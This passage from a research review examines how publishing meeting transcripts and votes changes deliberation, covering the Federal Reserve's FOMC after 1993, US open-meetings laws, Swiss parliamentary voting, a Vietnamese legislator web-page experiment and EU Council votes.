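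The topic measures are more sensitive to technical choices. Estimating the topic model involves random sampling, so the results can differ somewhat between runs. Using a different run reduced the newcomer gap on data topics in the economic discussion from 24% to almost zero. The count of numbers doesn't depend on the topic model, so it is better evidence of preparation.

Hansen and colleagues also ran a placebo test. They repeated the comparison using only meetings from before the change, as if the change had happened in October 1990. If newcomers and veterans had already been diverging, this test would show an effect too.

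| Newcomer gap | Real event, 1993 | Fake event, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, economic discussion | +48% | (+48%) |
| Numbers, policy discussion | +78% | (−27%) |
| Statements, policy discussion | −34% | (−19%) |
| Questions, policy discussion | −52% | (−24%) |
| Predicted agreement, policy discussion | +3.5% | (−0.1%) |

Among the counts and topic measures, the fake event had only one statistically significant effect, on the number of words in the policy discussion, where the real event had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that earlier trends do not explain their results. But with only about 600 observations, the test could have missed a sizeable trend. For numbers in the economic discussion, the fake event's estimated effect was as large as the real one's, though much less precise, and there was still a gap of 38% when the researchers enlarged the sample to 800. The fall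 in newcomers' statements and questions may also have been partly under way before 1993. The test provides stronger evidence that the rise in numbers in the policy discussion was not part of an earlier trend, because there was no similar rise in the earlier years.

Even if members really did cite more numbers, they may not have understood the economy better. A member who wants to look competent can add figures to her remarks without studying harder. Holmström's model is about effort that improves performance, and counting digits can't distinguish that from effort that only improves appearances.

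### Did newcomers become more influential?

If newcomers brought more information but were less open about their doubts, the meeting as a whole could have gained or lost. To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues built an influence score modelled on PageRank, the algorithm that ranks a web page highly when other highly ranked pages link to it. A member scores highly when influential colleagues later talk about the topics she raised.

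They begin with $S_{ij}$, the similarity between what member $i$ talked about and what member $j$ talked about later. For influence within a meeting, they compare $i$'s topics in the economic discussion with $j$'s in the policy discussion. For influence across meetings, they compare $i$'s topics in one policy discussion with $j$'s in the next. The scores $w_i$ then solve

$$w_i = \sum_j \frac{S_{ij}}{\sum_k S_{kj}}\, w_j .$$

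The fraction is member $i$'s share of the credit for what $j$ talked about, and it counts for more if $j$ is influential. The researchers also computed each member's influence on Greenspan alone, because in practice he made the decision and the committee advised him.

The version that compares successive meetings reflects how Laurence Meyer, a former governor, described the committee. He wrote that policy decisions often developed over at least a couple of meetings. He listened closely because the discussion could change his mind even when it was too late to change his vote.

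After 1993, newcomers' influence on the next meeting rose relative to veterans', by 0.8% to 5.5% on the committee as a whole and by 1.6% to 12.4% on Greenspan, depending on the similarity formula. All six estimates were significant at least at the 10% level. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the discipline effect was stronger than the conformity effect. In a plain-language summary of an earlier version of the paper, they say transparency made the meetings more informative on balance, although the debate became more sterile.

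This conclusion assumes that shared topics are evidence of useful information. Suppose a newcomer warns that inflation is about to rise, and her colleagues spend the next meeting explaining why she is wrong. Her score goes up just as it would if she had convinced them. It also goes up if she discusses something in the staff forecast that everyone was going to discuss next time anyway.

Conformity can raise the score across meetings. Suppose inflation dominates two policy discussions in a row. If a newcomer who used to raise unemployment now talks about inflation like everyone else, her topics will match those her colleagues raise at the next meeting more closely than before. The formula counts this as influence, although she has told them nothing new.

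The results are consistent with this explanation. By the three similarity formulas, newcomers moved 0.4%, 1.1% and 5.5% closer to the committee average in the policy discussion, though only the last change was significant. By the same formulas, their influence on the next meeting rose by 0.8%, 2.9% and 5.5%. The formulas with larger moves toward the average also had larger increases in influence, but this proves little by itself because some formulas may be more sensitive than others. Still, if conformity can raise the influence score, a higher score can't show that discipline outweighed conformity.

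The within-meeting score is less open to this objection because it starts from the economic discussion, where newcomers had moved away from the average. But in the placebo test, newcomers' influence on the committee rose at least as much after the fake change (2.4%, 3.3% and 7.8%) as after the real one (1.8%, 3.3% and 6.7%). The fake effects were not statistically significant, but they make it hard to attribute the increases after the real change to publication.

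It is therefore much less certain that the meetings gained information on balance than that members made longer statements with more numbers and asked fewer questions. Hansen and colleagues say that greater influence for newcomers does not imply better monetary policy.

### Other studies of the transcripts

Other researchers have analysed the same transcripts with different measures, and they disagree about whether deliberation suffered. In *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, Gardner and Woolley (2017) measured how often members gave reasons by compiling a dictionary of words and phrases people use when reasoning. They then calculated the share of sentences in each meeting from 1978 to 2007 that contained at least one. The share was 14.3% before the 1993 change and 18.6% after it.

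But the increase began almost exactly when Greenspan became chair in August 1987, six years too early for publication to have caused it. Once Gardner and Woolley controlled for who was chair, the state of the economy, members' length of service and several features of the meeting, publication had no significant effect on reasoning in either direction. Any comparison that reaches back before 1987 has to control for Greenspan's arrival. Meade and Stasavage's data and the main comparison by Hansen and colleagues both start in 1989, so they avoid this problem.

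Counting reasoning terms with a dictionary is a poor way to measure candor. A member who reads a well-argued script will probably use more of these terms than one who is thinking aloud, and the reasons in her script may not be the ones that persuaded her. Members could give as many reasons as before and still be less open about their doubts.

Gardner and Woolley also looked for signs of conversation. Members used fewer contractions such as "I'm" immediately after the change, which suggests more formal speech, but the effect mostly wore off. They addressed each other by name as often as before, and the speaker changed as often. These last two findings appear to contradict the fall in statements and questions that Hansen and colleagues report. They also appear to contradict an academic article by Gardner and Woolley themselves, which Hansen and colleagues cite as showing fewer speakers per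 100 words in the years around 1993.

The difference may come from what each team counted. Hansen and colleagues found less exchange only in the policy discussion, which makes up a fifth of the words spoken, during the eight years around the change. A fall there could disappear in an average over entire meetings and three decades. If so, members cut back on questioning each other mainly when they were deciding what to do.

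The closest support for Meade and Stasavage on conformity comes from *FOMC Responses to Calls for Transparency* (Acosta, 2015). It applied latent semantic analysis, a method that compares documents by their patterns of word use, to the transcripts and minutes from 1976 to 2008. After the 1993 decision, members' remarks within each meeting became more similar in content. Hansen and colleagues found no such general convergence in their core group. Members became more similar in the economic discussion by two of the three formulas used, but less similar in the policy discussion by one. Hansen and colleagues compared only the topics that predict dissent, which may explain part of the difference. Neither approach can show whether members were hiding disagreements or had fewer of them.

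In *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), Michael Egesdal, Michael Gill and Martin Rotemberg describe comparing the FOMC's meeting transcripts with its public summaries. The FOMC had always written the summaries for outsiders, so the three asked whether members began to talk more like the summaries once outsiders would read the transcripts too. The two did become more alike, mostly because the language in the meetings changed. Members said "growth", "market" and "inflation" more often, and "think" much less often.

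The decline of "think" may mean that people offered fewer tentative views, since they often introduce such views with "I think". But an editor might also cut the phrase to make a transcript easier to read. Egesdal and his co-authors reject the idea that the transcription changed as contrary to the historical evidence, but the Federal Reserve did start light editing at about that time. The study by Hansen and colleagues can't help settle this, because they removed "think" from the vocabulary they analyzed, reasoning that it appears in too many statements to be informative.

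Unlike word counts, interviews can provide evidence of why members changed how they spoke. Schonhardt-Bailey's 2013 book *Deliberating American Monetary Policy* combines automated analysis of FOMC transcripts and congressional hearings from 1976 to 2008 with in-depth interviews with participants. She drafted one chapter with Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England, in *In Their Own Words* (Bailey and Schonhardt-Bailey, 2011). Former members may have spoken more openly to a fellow central banker than to an academic alone. But the interviews depend on memories of meetings held years earlier, and the public argument over the transcripts could have shaped those memories.

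Recent work on the transcripts has mostly turned to other questions. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, built a dataset of FOMC discussions from 1966 to 1990. The dataset ends three years before members learned about the transcripts, so researchers cannot use it to test the effect of the 1993 change. It could, however, give them a longer baseline for how members talked beforehand.

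### Publishing only the prepared part

Hansen and colleagues found preparation and conformity in different parts of the meeting, and they suggest that a central bank could therefore publish the part that members prepare in advance and keep the rest private. They point to the Bank of England, whose Monetary Policy Committee met over two days at the time. Members debated freely on the first day and read out prepared statements explaining their positions on the second. In August 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. This would give members a reason to argue their positions carefully in the statements, and they could still change their minds the day before. However, outsiders would never read the discussion in which members made up their minds.

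## Discussion that moves to unrecorded settings

Committee members who stop arguing on the record may still argue elsewhere. In 1993 Greenspan predicted that if Congress opened FOMC meetings, members would talk one on one beforehand and use the meeting to announce positions they had already agreed on. Swank and colleagues, who quote him, call such a conversation a pre-meeting. Nobody films it or takes minutes, and it can be just a quick exchange in a colleague's office. They give the example of the Dutch parliament, which debates in public while politicians settle many decisions in private. Dutch politicians promise open debate before elections, then go back to bargaining behind closed doors after forming a government.

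A pre-meeting lets members find out who disagrees, choose a decision, and then all support it on the record. If every member takes part, they are about as frank with each other as they were when meetings were closed, and outsiders learn about as little. If only some take part, the others hear the case for a decision but not the doubts their colleagues had about it, and they speak after those colleagues have made up their minds.

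### When only some members meet beforehand

Swank and colleagues model a committee of two governors and one regional bank president. The governors work in the same building in Washington and can easily meet before the official meeting, but the president works in another city and cannot join them.

In the reputation model described earlier, disagreement makes members look less able. Suppose each member has a 50% chance of being smart. If the two governors disagree in front of outsiders, the president will side with one and isolate the other, so each governor has an expected reputation of about 0.33 (the average of 0.50 and 0.17). If they agree on a common line beforehand and outsiders suspect nothing, each governor's expected reputation rises to 0.57, which gives them a strong reason to meet.

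The damage depends on how much agreement a rate change ought to require. Suppose a change is worthwhile whenever at least two of the three members privately favor it. If the governors disagree, the president's view should decide. But governors who care enough about their reputations will already have agreed on a common position. In the model, they choose to leave rates alone, because wrongly doing so does less harm than wrongly changing them. A president who favors a change then sees two colleagues who both seem to oppose it. With the same 50% chance of being smart, the governors disagree 37.5% of the time, and the president favors a change in half of those cases. If the governors always agree to leave rates alone, the committee fails to make a worthwhile change at about 19% of its meetings. This mistake would not happen in a fully closed meeting, where the president would hear the governors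 disagree, or in a recorded meeting without a pre-meeting.

The comparison is less clear if a change is worthwhile only when all three members favor it. As described earlier, a closed committee may then change rates with only two members convinced. Governors who meet beforehand may try to do the same, and it takes less concern for their reputations to make them try, but a bad change passes only if the president happens to favor it too. Swank and colleagues conclude that openness with partial pre-meetings is "typically inferior" to a closed process. Their analysis is more mixed, because in this case the closed committee does worse when its members care a great deal about their reputations.

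Swank and Visser, two of the three researchers, later revised the theory in *Is Transparency to no avail?* (2007). They pointed out that a deal struck in private still has to pass in the official meeting, where a member who thinks the decision is a bad one can oppose it on the record. This hurts his reputation, so he will do it only if it changes the outcome, and the member who cares least about his reputation is the most likely to try. His vote alone can stop a change that requires unanimity, but under majority rule he needs enough colleagues to join him. The possibility that someone will oppose the deal rules out the worst ones.

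On the other hand, a pre-meeting has no formal voting rule, so seniority, prestige and skill at persuasion can decide the outcome, which makes it harder to predict. *Is Transparency To No Avail?* (Swank and Visser, 2013) concludes in the abstract of its published version that transparency does not improve accountability but might improve the decision. The theory therefore gives no general ranking of open and closed meetings.

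### Pre-meetings at the Federal Reserve

Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, confirmed in his memoir that FOMC members talked before meetings. In a passage that Hansen and colleagues quote, he recalled that when he started, Greenspan visited each governor individually during the week before a meeting and explained his view of the economy and which way he was leaning on interest rates. Meyer thought Greenspan did this to make sure he had the votes.

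Greenspan later gave up the visits and shared his views at a meeting of the Board of Governors on the Monday before the FOMC met. Meyer described the Monday discussion as "a much truer give-and-take" than the next day's meeting, where members gave prepackaged presentations. The regional bank presidents did not take part.

Meyer had little reason to invent this account, which doesn't flatter the official meeting. But he arrived more than two years after members learned about the transcripts, so he could not observe what Greenspan did before they knew. Greenspan may have been visiting governors since 1987. His 1993 prediction suggests he did not consider such talks normal at the time, but he made it while arguing against disclosure.

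Swank and colleagues used Meade's codes to compare the 32 meetings of 1989–92 with the 32 meetings of 1994–97. They left out 1993 because it is unclear when in that year members began to expect publication. If governors had moved their disagreements into pre-meetings, they should have dissented much less on the record after 1993, and the presidents' rate of dissent should have changed less. The table covers voting members only. The figures for presidents are the published totals minus the figures for governors.

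| Number of | 1989–92 | 1994–97 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced dissents by governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Voiced dissents by presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Dissenting votes by governors | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Dissenting votes by presidents | 19 | 11 | −42% |
| Governors' voiced dissents followed by a vote for Greenspan's proposal | 9 | 3 | −67% |
| Presidents' voiced dissents followed by a vote for Greenspan's proposal | 18 | 13 | −28% |

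The theory predicts the difference between governors and presidents. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) call the evidence "suggestive" in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, which reports a later version of the test. That seems right, because other explanations fit the counts about as well.

The numbers are small, and the Board's membership was changing. Voiced dissents could have fallen from 17 to 5 because two or three outspoken governors left, even if no discussion moved to unrecorded settings.

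Dissenting votes are a bigger problem because they fell by 63% overall, more than voiced dissents did (44%), even though they had always been public and the transcripts gave members no new reason to avoid them. Pre-meetings could explain this, since a governor whom Greenspan had already persuaded had no reason to vote against him. Greenspan's growing authority or greater agreement within the committee could also explain it. Meade and Stasavage reported that voting did not change, perhaps because they adjusted for the state of the economy, whereas these counts are unadjusted.

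Swank and colleagues also say that speech and voting converged after 1993. Members objected aloud but voted yes 27 times in the earlier period and 16 times in the later one. But these cases made up 56% of voiced dissents in the earlier period and 59% in the later one, so a member who objected aloud was no more likely than before to vote no.

In 2006, Swank and colleagues argued that monetary policy had not become less contentious, partly because the committee changed interest rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one. Five looks too low for a period with such a long series of rate cuts, so the count probably leaves out cuts between meetings. The 2007 version drops this comparison but still counts the meetings at which the committee's decision did not match the direction it had signaled at the previous meeting. There were five in the earlier period and eight in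 the later one. These surprises suggest that the economy was no easier to read, but members can still agree on how to respond to a surprise.

The 2007 version also disputes Meade and Stasavage's explanation that dissent fell because members conformed to what earlier speakers had said. Swank and colleagues object that members prepared more statements in advance, whereas a member who wanted to go along with the group would have prepared fewer and waited to hear the others.

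In his memoir, Meyer gives another reason why members read from scripts. Colleagues told him that presentations had been more spontaneous before the decision to publish transcripts. Members then began to write out their remarks because they wanted to sound coherent and graceful to someone reading them five years later, and he soon did the same. If so, members had a reason to read from scripts even if they were not conforming and had not already talked in private.

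### What the presidents did

Presidents were not part of the Board's discussions, so we can use their data to test whether the changes that Hansen and colleagues found in the transcripts came only from governors taking their debate elsewhere. If they did, the changes should disappear when governors are excluded. In the policy discussion, they grew instead. The table compares the newcomer gaps for presidents with those for the whole core group.

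| Newcomer gap, policy discussion | All core members | Presidents only |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | −34% | −60% |
| Questions | −52% | −81% |
| Numbers | +78% | +189% |
| Predicted agreement with Greenspan | +3.5% | +4.1% |

All of these estimates are statistically significant, but some of the results for the economic discussion got weaker. For example, newcomers' move away from the committee's average topics was smaller among presidents alone and no longer significant.

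Hansen and colleagues conclude that pre-meetings do not explain their results. Newer presidents asked fewer questions, and they could not have moved those questions to a Board meeting they didn't attend. But a president could still telephone Greenspan or another president. Pre-meetings may also have affected presidents indirectly. If the governors arrived with a settled decision, a new president may have seen little point in questioning it, while a veteran would have been more willing to try.

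The check also does not show that governors kept debating on the record. Hansen and colleagues doubt that the whole committee could have settled policy informally, partly because the FOMC voluntarily stays close to a federal open-meetings law that would forbid all its members from meeting privately. But they accept that individual governors talked with Greenspan. The most natural reading of both studies is that some of the governors' candor moved out of the official meeting, and that newer presidents, who had no equivalent private setting, became less inquisitive.

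### Federal agencies under the Sunshine Act

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, the open-meetings law that the FOMC follows closely, generally requires federal agencies run by a group of commissioners, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to meet in public. These agencies may close a meeting for certain reasons, but they usually still have to keep a complete transcript or recording, according to *Government in the Sunshine Act* by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent agency that advises on how federal agencies should work. Commissioners who want an unrecorded conversation therefore usually have to talk in a way that doesn't count as a meeting under the Act.

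By 1984, ACUS thought this was harming the agencies. In *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act*, it said collegiality among commissioners had diminished. It suggested letting them discuss the broad outlines of policy in closed meetings, as long as they considered the matter in public before the final decision. This would in effect have let them all attend a legal pre-meeting.

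In 1995 a special committee of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) concluded that the Government in the Sunshine Act obstructed deliberation. According to Government Technology's *Dodging the Sunshine*, a Washington attorney told a House subcommittee that the ACUS committee had recommended a five-to-seven-year pilot program in which agencies could meet in private if they published a detailed summary within five days. The summary would have listed the participants and subjects and described the nature of the discussion (ACUS 2014).

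The committee based its report on a public hearing and numerous meetings. Hernandez reports in *Revamping Of Federal Sunshine Act Halted* that the committee never presented its findings to the full Conference, which had lost its funding. The committee's conclusion therefore summarizes what people told it and lacks the approval of the body that set it up. Commissioners are well placed to know whether they avoid talking to each other, but the Act restricts them, which gives them a reason to blame it for problems that have other causes. The pilot program would have been more informative than the hearing, because researchers could have compared the same agencies under both sets of rules.

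Commissioners can also do business in ways the Act doesn't cover. When ACUS reviewed its earlier work in 2014, it listed overreliance on such methods as a separate concern from the damage to collegiality. The two are related, because commissioners who rarely talk as a group have to work things out by other means. A commentary from the Cato Institute argues that the Act sidelines commissioners at the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which rules on disputes over workplace safety, and leaves much of the deliberation to their staff. If that is right, the Act weakens the influence of the people the president appointed to decide. But the commentary is an opinion piece about one agency.

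Better counts exist for a different law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which covers panels of outside advisers. The Washington Times (2015) reported a Congressional Research Service finding that agencies closed 71% of these panels' meetings in fiscal 2013 and 2014. The average in George W. Bush's second term was 67.6%. The panels held more than 7,000 meetings in 2014, according to Public Citizen's *Congressional Research Service on regulatory secrecy*, so the sample is large. These figures show that agencies often close meetings when the law lets them, but not that members speak more frankly in the closed ones. Agencies may close meetings for other reasons, such as protecting the confidential material that some advisers handle as peer reviewers.

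### University boards and presidential searches

Every US state has laws that require the governing boards of public universities to meet in the open. For *Governing in the Sunshine* (2004), Hearn, McLendon and Gilchrist interviewed 92 people, mostly in six states, about how these laws worked in practice. The interviewees included board members and university presidents, as well as journalists, legislators and state attorneys general.

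Board members said they were often reluctant to discuss controversial issues in public, so boards discussed them superficially or avoided them. Some feared "appearing stupid in public" if they asked questions. This resembles the fall in questions at the FOMC, but the board members were worried about an audience in the room or the next day's newspaper, so their accounts are evidence about publicity that comes much sooner.

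In some states, board members formed work groups too small to count as a quorum (the number of members a board needs to do official business). These groups let them learn about an issue without an audience. Where the law allowed retreats, people described them as especially useful for getting to know each other and thinking creatively. The drawback of a work group, as with the governors' Monday meeting, is that members outside it miss the discussion.

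Nearly all the board members and senior officials said their boards tried hard to obey the law, though a few described coming close to breaking it. Officials have a reason to understate how often they evade a law, so their admissions are more credible than their denials. Their complaints about lost candor deserve more caution, because one of the two organizations that commissioned the study was the national association of governing boards, whose members would gain from looser rules. Still, many of the same people praised openness. They said universities would lose public support without it, and some thought public participation had improved their boards' work. People who only wanted to repeal the laws would probably not have said so.

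Hearn and colleagues acknowledge that it would be impossible to determine the laws' precise effects. Their interviews show what people believed the laws did, but do not measure how boards talked before the laws or would have talked without them.

Critics complained that disclosure discouraged good candidates from applying to be university presidents. Most senior university officials said that sitting presidents rarely applied for similar jobs elsewhere, because they could lose support at their own universities once their names came out. This favored candidates from lower-level positions. Some journalists agreed, and their agreement is stronger evidence because journalists usually benefit from disclosure. Advocates of open records replied that publicity screens out people who aren't serious about the job. Counting the sitting presidents who applied under different disclosure rules would help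 show whether the laws reduced applications, but it couldn't establish why.

Many universities hired private search firms, which could approach people through their own networks. Critics called this "hiring people to hide paper". Most interviewees wanted the early stages of a search to be confidential and the later stages open. ACUS had proposed a similar arrangement for federal commissioners.

### Disclosure of documents

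Freedom-of-information laws let people request documents that officials have already written, so the easiest way to avoid disclosure is to write less. A 2006 study by Roberts, cited by Swank and Visser, describes public bodies in the United Kingdom, Canada and elsewhere that responded to these laws by formally challenging the rules, changing how they kept records, or failing to create records.

These examples show that some officials changed what they wrote down, but not how common this was or whether officials became less frank with each other. An official who telephones a colleague instead of writing a memo may be more candid, but someone who joins the office a year later will have no record to read. It is hard to measure how often this happens by counting documents, because a thin file might mean that officials avoided writing or that they had little to discuss. Asking officials is also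 unreliable, since few will admit to having kept something off paper to avoid disclosure.

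## Speaking to an outside audience: legislatures, negotiations and televised courts

FOMC members are not elected, and most of them worry about their reputation for competence. Elected representatives, diplomats and lobbyists speak for other people, who may be watching. They have a reason to look loyal whatever they think of the arguments they hear, so they are more tempted than central bankers to posture for an outside audience.

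Posturing and conformity both keep people from saying what they believe, but they can have opposite effects on a transcript. A central banker who conforms drops an objection to avoid standing alone, whereas a delegate who postures may keep making one she no longer believes because her voters expect her to fight. When publicity leads to posturing, it can produce more stated disagreement and fewer changes of position.

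### Why a delegate may refuse a good compromise

The political scientist David Stasavage modelled this problem in *Polarization and Publicity* (2007). In his model, representatives of groups with different views meet to choose a policy. A representative may know something about the policy that her group doesn't, and the group is unsure whether she shares its interests. If the debate is public, the group judges her by what she says.

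To take an invented example, suppose a union sends a delegate to talks on pension reform. The union's members think there is an 80% chance that she is loyal and a 20% chance that she secretly favors the employers. A disloyal delegate always argues for compromise. A loyal one argues for it only if she learns during the talks that the pension fund is close to insolvency, which happens a quarter of the time. If loyal delegates speak honestly, the probability that a delegate who calls for compromise is loyal is

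$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.25}{0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 1} = 0.5 .$$

If she holds firm, the members are certain she is loyal, because a disloyal delegate never holds firm. So a loyal delegate who discovers that the fund is in trouble has a reputation of 0.5 if she says so and 1 if she keeps quiet. She will keep quiet if she cares enough about her position in the union.

Her incentive to hold firm gets stronger if the members recognize this. Once they expect loyal delegates to hold firm whatever they learn, they assume that only a disloyal one would call for compromise, and the reputation of anyone who does so falls to zero. Expecting conformity has the opposite effect in the earlier model of a rate-setting committee, because outsiders who expect members to conform give them less credit for agreeing.

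The members also learn less from a public debate. They could infer from an honest delegate's refusal to compromise that the fund was probably sound, but not if she would have refused anyway. Behind closed doors, she can respond to what she learns about the fund. She still has to defend the final agreement, but the members can't tell who first suggested it, and the fact that both sides accepted it is some evidence that it was necessary. Stasavage concludes that private debate can do more than public debate to bring divided groups closer together.

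But a disloyal delegate can also give way more easily when nobody is watching. Members who strongly suspect their delegate of disloyalty may reasonably prefer open talks, even if they sometimes lose a good compromise.

### Respect and reasons in parliamentary debates

If representatives posture in public, they should be less willing to admit that their opponents have a point. *Deliberative Politics in Action* (Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2004) tested ideas of this kind on debates from the parliaments of Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. It used a Discourse Quality Index, for which coders read each speech that makes a demand and score it on several scales. The two most relevant scales are roughly these.

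| Score | Level of justification | Respect for counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The speaker gives no reason | The speaker ignores them |
| 1 | She gives a reason but doesn't connect it to her demand | She mentions them only to disparage them |
| 2 | She gives one complete reason | She mentions them neutrally |
| 3 | She gives two or more complete reasons | She says that they have merit |

Speakers scored higher on respect for each other's arguments behind closed doors, and higher on justifying their own demands in public. *The Deliberative Dimensions of Legislatures* (Steiner, Steenbergen and colleagues, 2005), a later summary of the project, lists closed doors among the conditions that favor deliberation, mainly because they make exchanges more respectful. The other conditions include a consensus-based political system and an issue on which the parties are not far apart.

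The political scientists Bächtiger and Lindell chose a Swiss committee debate from the 1990s, on a new constitutional article about languages, as an example of parliamentary debate at its best. Speakers in that debate showed explicit respect for counterarguments 26.0% of the time, compared with 11.7% in parliamentary debates generally. The committee met in private, but its members also disagreed relatively little and wanted a solution that every language group could accept, so the 14-point gap reflects all of these conditions together.

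The broader comparison has a similar problem. Closed parliamentary debates mostly take place in committees, which are small and meet while members can still amend a bill. By the time the full chamber debates the bill in public, the parties have usually settled their positions. A speaker who had already lost the argument in committee might sound less respectful in the chamber even if nobody were watching.

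Politeness can also conceal disagreement, so people may not have said what they believed even when the respect score is high. But a posturing delegate would avoid admitting that an opponent's argument has merit, so this scale is a better test of posturing than a count of dissents.

Some legislators do give way in public. Steiner and colleagues open their book with Rhinow, a Swiss legislator who withdrew a proposal in a plenary session because many French speakers opposed it. He cited the importance of peace between the language groups and asked for nothing in return. An audience that valued this peace would have admired him, so he probably lost little by yielding publicly.

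It isn't obvious which scale matters more. Bächtiger and Beste point out in *Deliberative Citizens, (Non)Deliberative Politicians* (2017) that justification and respect serve different goals. Well-justified speeches help voters who want to know why their representative supports a bill. Negotiators who need an agreement benefit more from hearing which of their arguments the other side accepts.

### Published votes in the Swiss upper house

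Until 2013, members of the upper house of the Swiss parliament voted by raising their hands. The parliament had put videos of the sessions online since 2006, so outsiders could see how a member voted, but only by watching the recording. After several embarrassing counting errors, the chamber introduced electronic voting in spring 2014 and began to publish individual votes on some kinds of decisions, including the final vote on each bill.

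Benesch, Bütler and Hofer (2016), in *Transparency in Parliamentary Voting*, used this change to study how publishing votes affects party loyalty. Their comparison group was the lower house, which had published its members' votes since 2007 and voted on the same bills, usually on the same day. They measured how often members voted against their party's majority in almost 300 final votes. Because the change came halfway through a four-year term, they could assume that members' beliefs stayed much the same.

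Before the change, upper-house members broke with their party in about 10% of their final votes. Publication reduced this by 1.9 percentage points relative to the lower house, so about one more member per vote followed the party. This estimate was significant only at the 10% level. The researchers also tried counting the winter 2012 session as transparent, because the counting errors had drawn media attention to members' votes. The estimate then rose to 2.9 points and was significant at the 5% level.

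Two members from the same canton (one of the regions the upper house represents) also became less likely to vote alike when their parties disagreed. Publicity thus reduced disagreement within parties and increased it between them, as one would expect if members were trying to look loyal to their parties.

Nearly all of the change came from members who joined their party in voting no. Parliament rejects only about 1% of bills at this stage, so these votes almost never affected the outcome and served mainly to send a message. Benesch and colleagues found the strongest effects in the Social Democrats and the Swiss People's Party, the largest parties at either end of the political spectrum.

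This may be posturing, but the votes don't reveal what members believed. A member who voted with her party after 2014 may have agreed with it all along and previously voted yes out of courtesy to colleagues from other parties. The new system also displayed every member's vote on a board in the chamber, so colleagues could see it immediately. The researchers used the seating plan to test whether this visibility explained their results and concluded that it did not.

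Supporters of the old system had feared that electronic voting would damage the chamber's open discussions and cross-party cooperation. The voting results make this fear more plausible, but testing it would require coding the debates.

### Web pages for Vietnamese delegates

In the Swiss study, the researchers had to find a chamber that resembled the upper house, but Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, could choose at random which politicians received more publicity. They worked with VietnamNet, Vietnam's leading online newspaper, which created web pages for 144 delegates to the National Assembly. Another 318 delegates served as the comparison group.

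The newspaper introduced the delegates over four months in early 2010. Just before the assembly's session began, it hand-delivered a letter telling each of the 144 that a large audience was following their page. During the session it posted transcripts of each delegate's speeches and a daily scorecard, which counted the delegate's questions that criticised the government and compared their performance with others'. The assembly already broadcast parts of its sessions and posted transcripts online, but the transcripts ran to 200 pages or more, and the researchers and several assistants had needed over a month to tally what each delegate said. The experiment therefore tested the effect of making named statements easy to find in a meeting that was already partly public.

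Vietnamese delegates speak in two settings. In debates on draft laws, they comment in detail on the text, which rarely embarrasses anyone important. In query sessions, they question government ministers, sometimes pointedly. The researchers expected publicity to make delegates more active in the debates and more cautious in the query sessions. Vietnam has only one party, and its officials largely control who can stand for election. Those officials would not want the public to see delegates challenging ministers.

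On average, the web pages had no detectable effect on either activity. But delegates asked an average of only 0.37 questions in the session, and the estimated effect of a web page was 0.02 questions, with a 95% range from about −0.27 to +0.31. So the experiment could have missed an effect that removed most of the questions.

The researchers also found that the effect depended on how many people in a delegate's province could read the page. The table applies the coefficients from their fullest models to a province with one internet subscription per 100 residents, close to the average, and to one with eight, about the level in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City.

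| Estimated effect of a web page | 1 subscription per 100 residents | 8 subscriptions per 100 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, compared with the previous session | +0.09 | −1.16 |
| Critical share of questions, compared with the previous session | +0.9 points | −12.1 points |
| Questions, compared with the average of five earlier sessions | −0.04 | −0.44 |
| Critical share of questions, compared with the average of five earlier sessions | +0.2 points | −5.0 points |
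| Speeches on draft laws, no earlier baseline | −0.01 | +0.63 |

Delegates in the best-connected places questioned ministers less and spoke more about draft laws. As with new FOMC members, publicity seems to have increased visible effort and reduced riskier speech.

The headline figures, one question fewer and over 12 points less criticism, use the previous session as the baseline. Against the average of five earlier sessions, which is less likely to reflect one unusual session, the effects are less than half as large. (The article's text gives them as 0.6 of a question and 0.8%, which doesn't match the coefficients in its table.)

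A bigger problem is that the researchers assigned web pages at random but could not do the same with internet access. The estimates for eight subscriptions depend heavily on two cities, which differ from the rest of the country in many other ways. For example, delegates from Hanoi may have reacted more strongly because they live closer to the country's leaders. Malesky and colleagues controlled for whether a province was a major city, but this only accounts for differences in how active city delegates were overall. They call this part of the analysis more speculative. They found the same pattern when they replaced internet use with urbanisation or the share of college students, but big cities score highly on those measures too.

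Anderson disputed the experiment's negative conclusion in *Sunshine works*, a World Bank comment. Even if all of the estimates are right, a web page made little difference in a typical province.

The delegates had reason to be careful. In the 2011 election, those with web pages were 9.5 percentage points less likely to win renomination, though this was significant only at the 10% level. Each question asked was associated with a vote share 4.8 points higher among winning candidates without a web page, but about one point lower among those with one. The researchers found no sign that voters had reacted to the pages, and think officials were punishing delegates for speaking up in front of a larger audience.

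A pilot study in Uganda, which had competitive elections, gave a very different result. According to Malesky and colleagues, members of parliament whose records appeared on scorecards were 50% more likely to take part in later sessions. Politicians have good reason to speak more when their audience rewards activity, but participation figures don't show whether they say what they think.

### Ministers and judges

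Ministers from European Union member states negotiate and pass EU laws in the Council. Since 2009, they have had to debate and vote on draft laws in public, though national officials still do most of the bargaining in private beforehand. Governments use the public votes to show voters at home where they stand. Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil, in *Government Responsiveness in the European Union* (2017), found that governments were more likely to oppose laws extending the EU's powers when their voters were sceptical of the EU, especially when European integration was a prominent issue in the country's politics.

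This is consistent with posturing, but also with governments representing their voters as they should. A minister who opposes a law because her voters dislike it may have opposed it just as firmly in private. Telling the two apart would require knowing what governments argued for in the closed working groups.

Most Council votes pass with little or no opposition. In *The Silence of Ministers* (2013), Stéphanie Novak attributes this partly to ministers' fear of blame. A minister who votes against a law that passes shows her voters that she lost, so she may prefer to drop her objection and claim that her concerns were met. Being watched by voters can therefore encourage a minister to object loudly while she might still win and to go quiet once she has lost.

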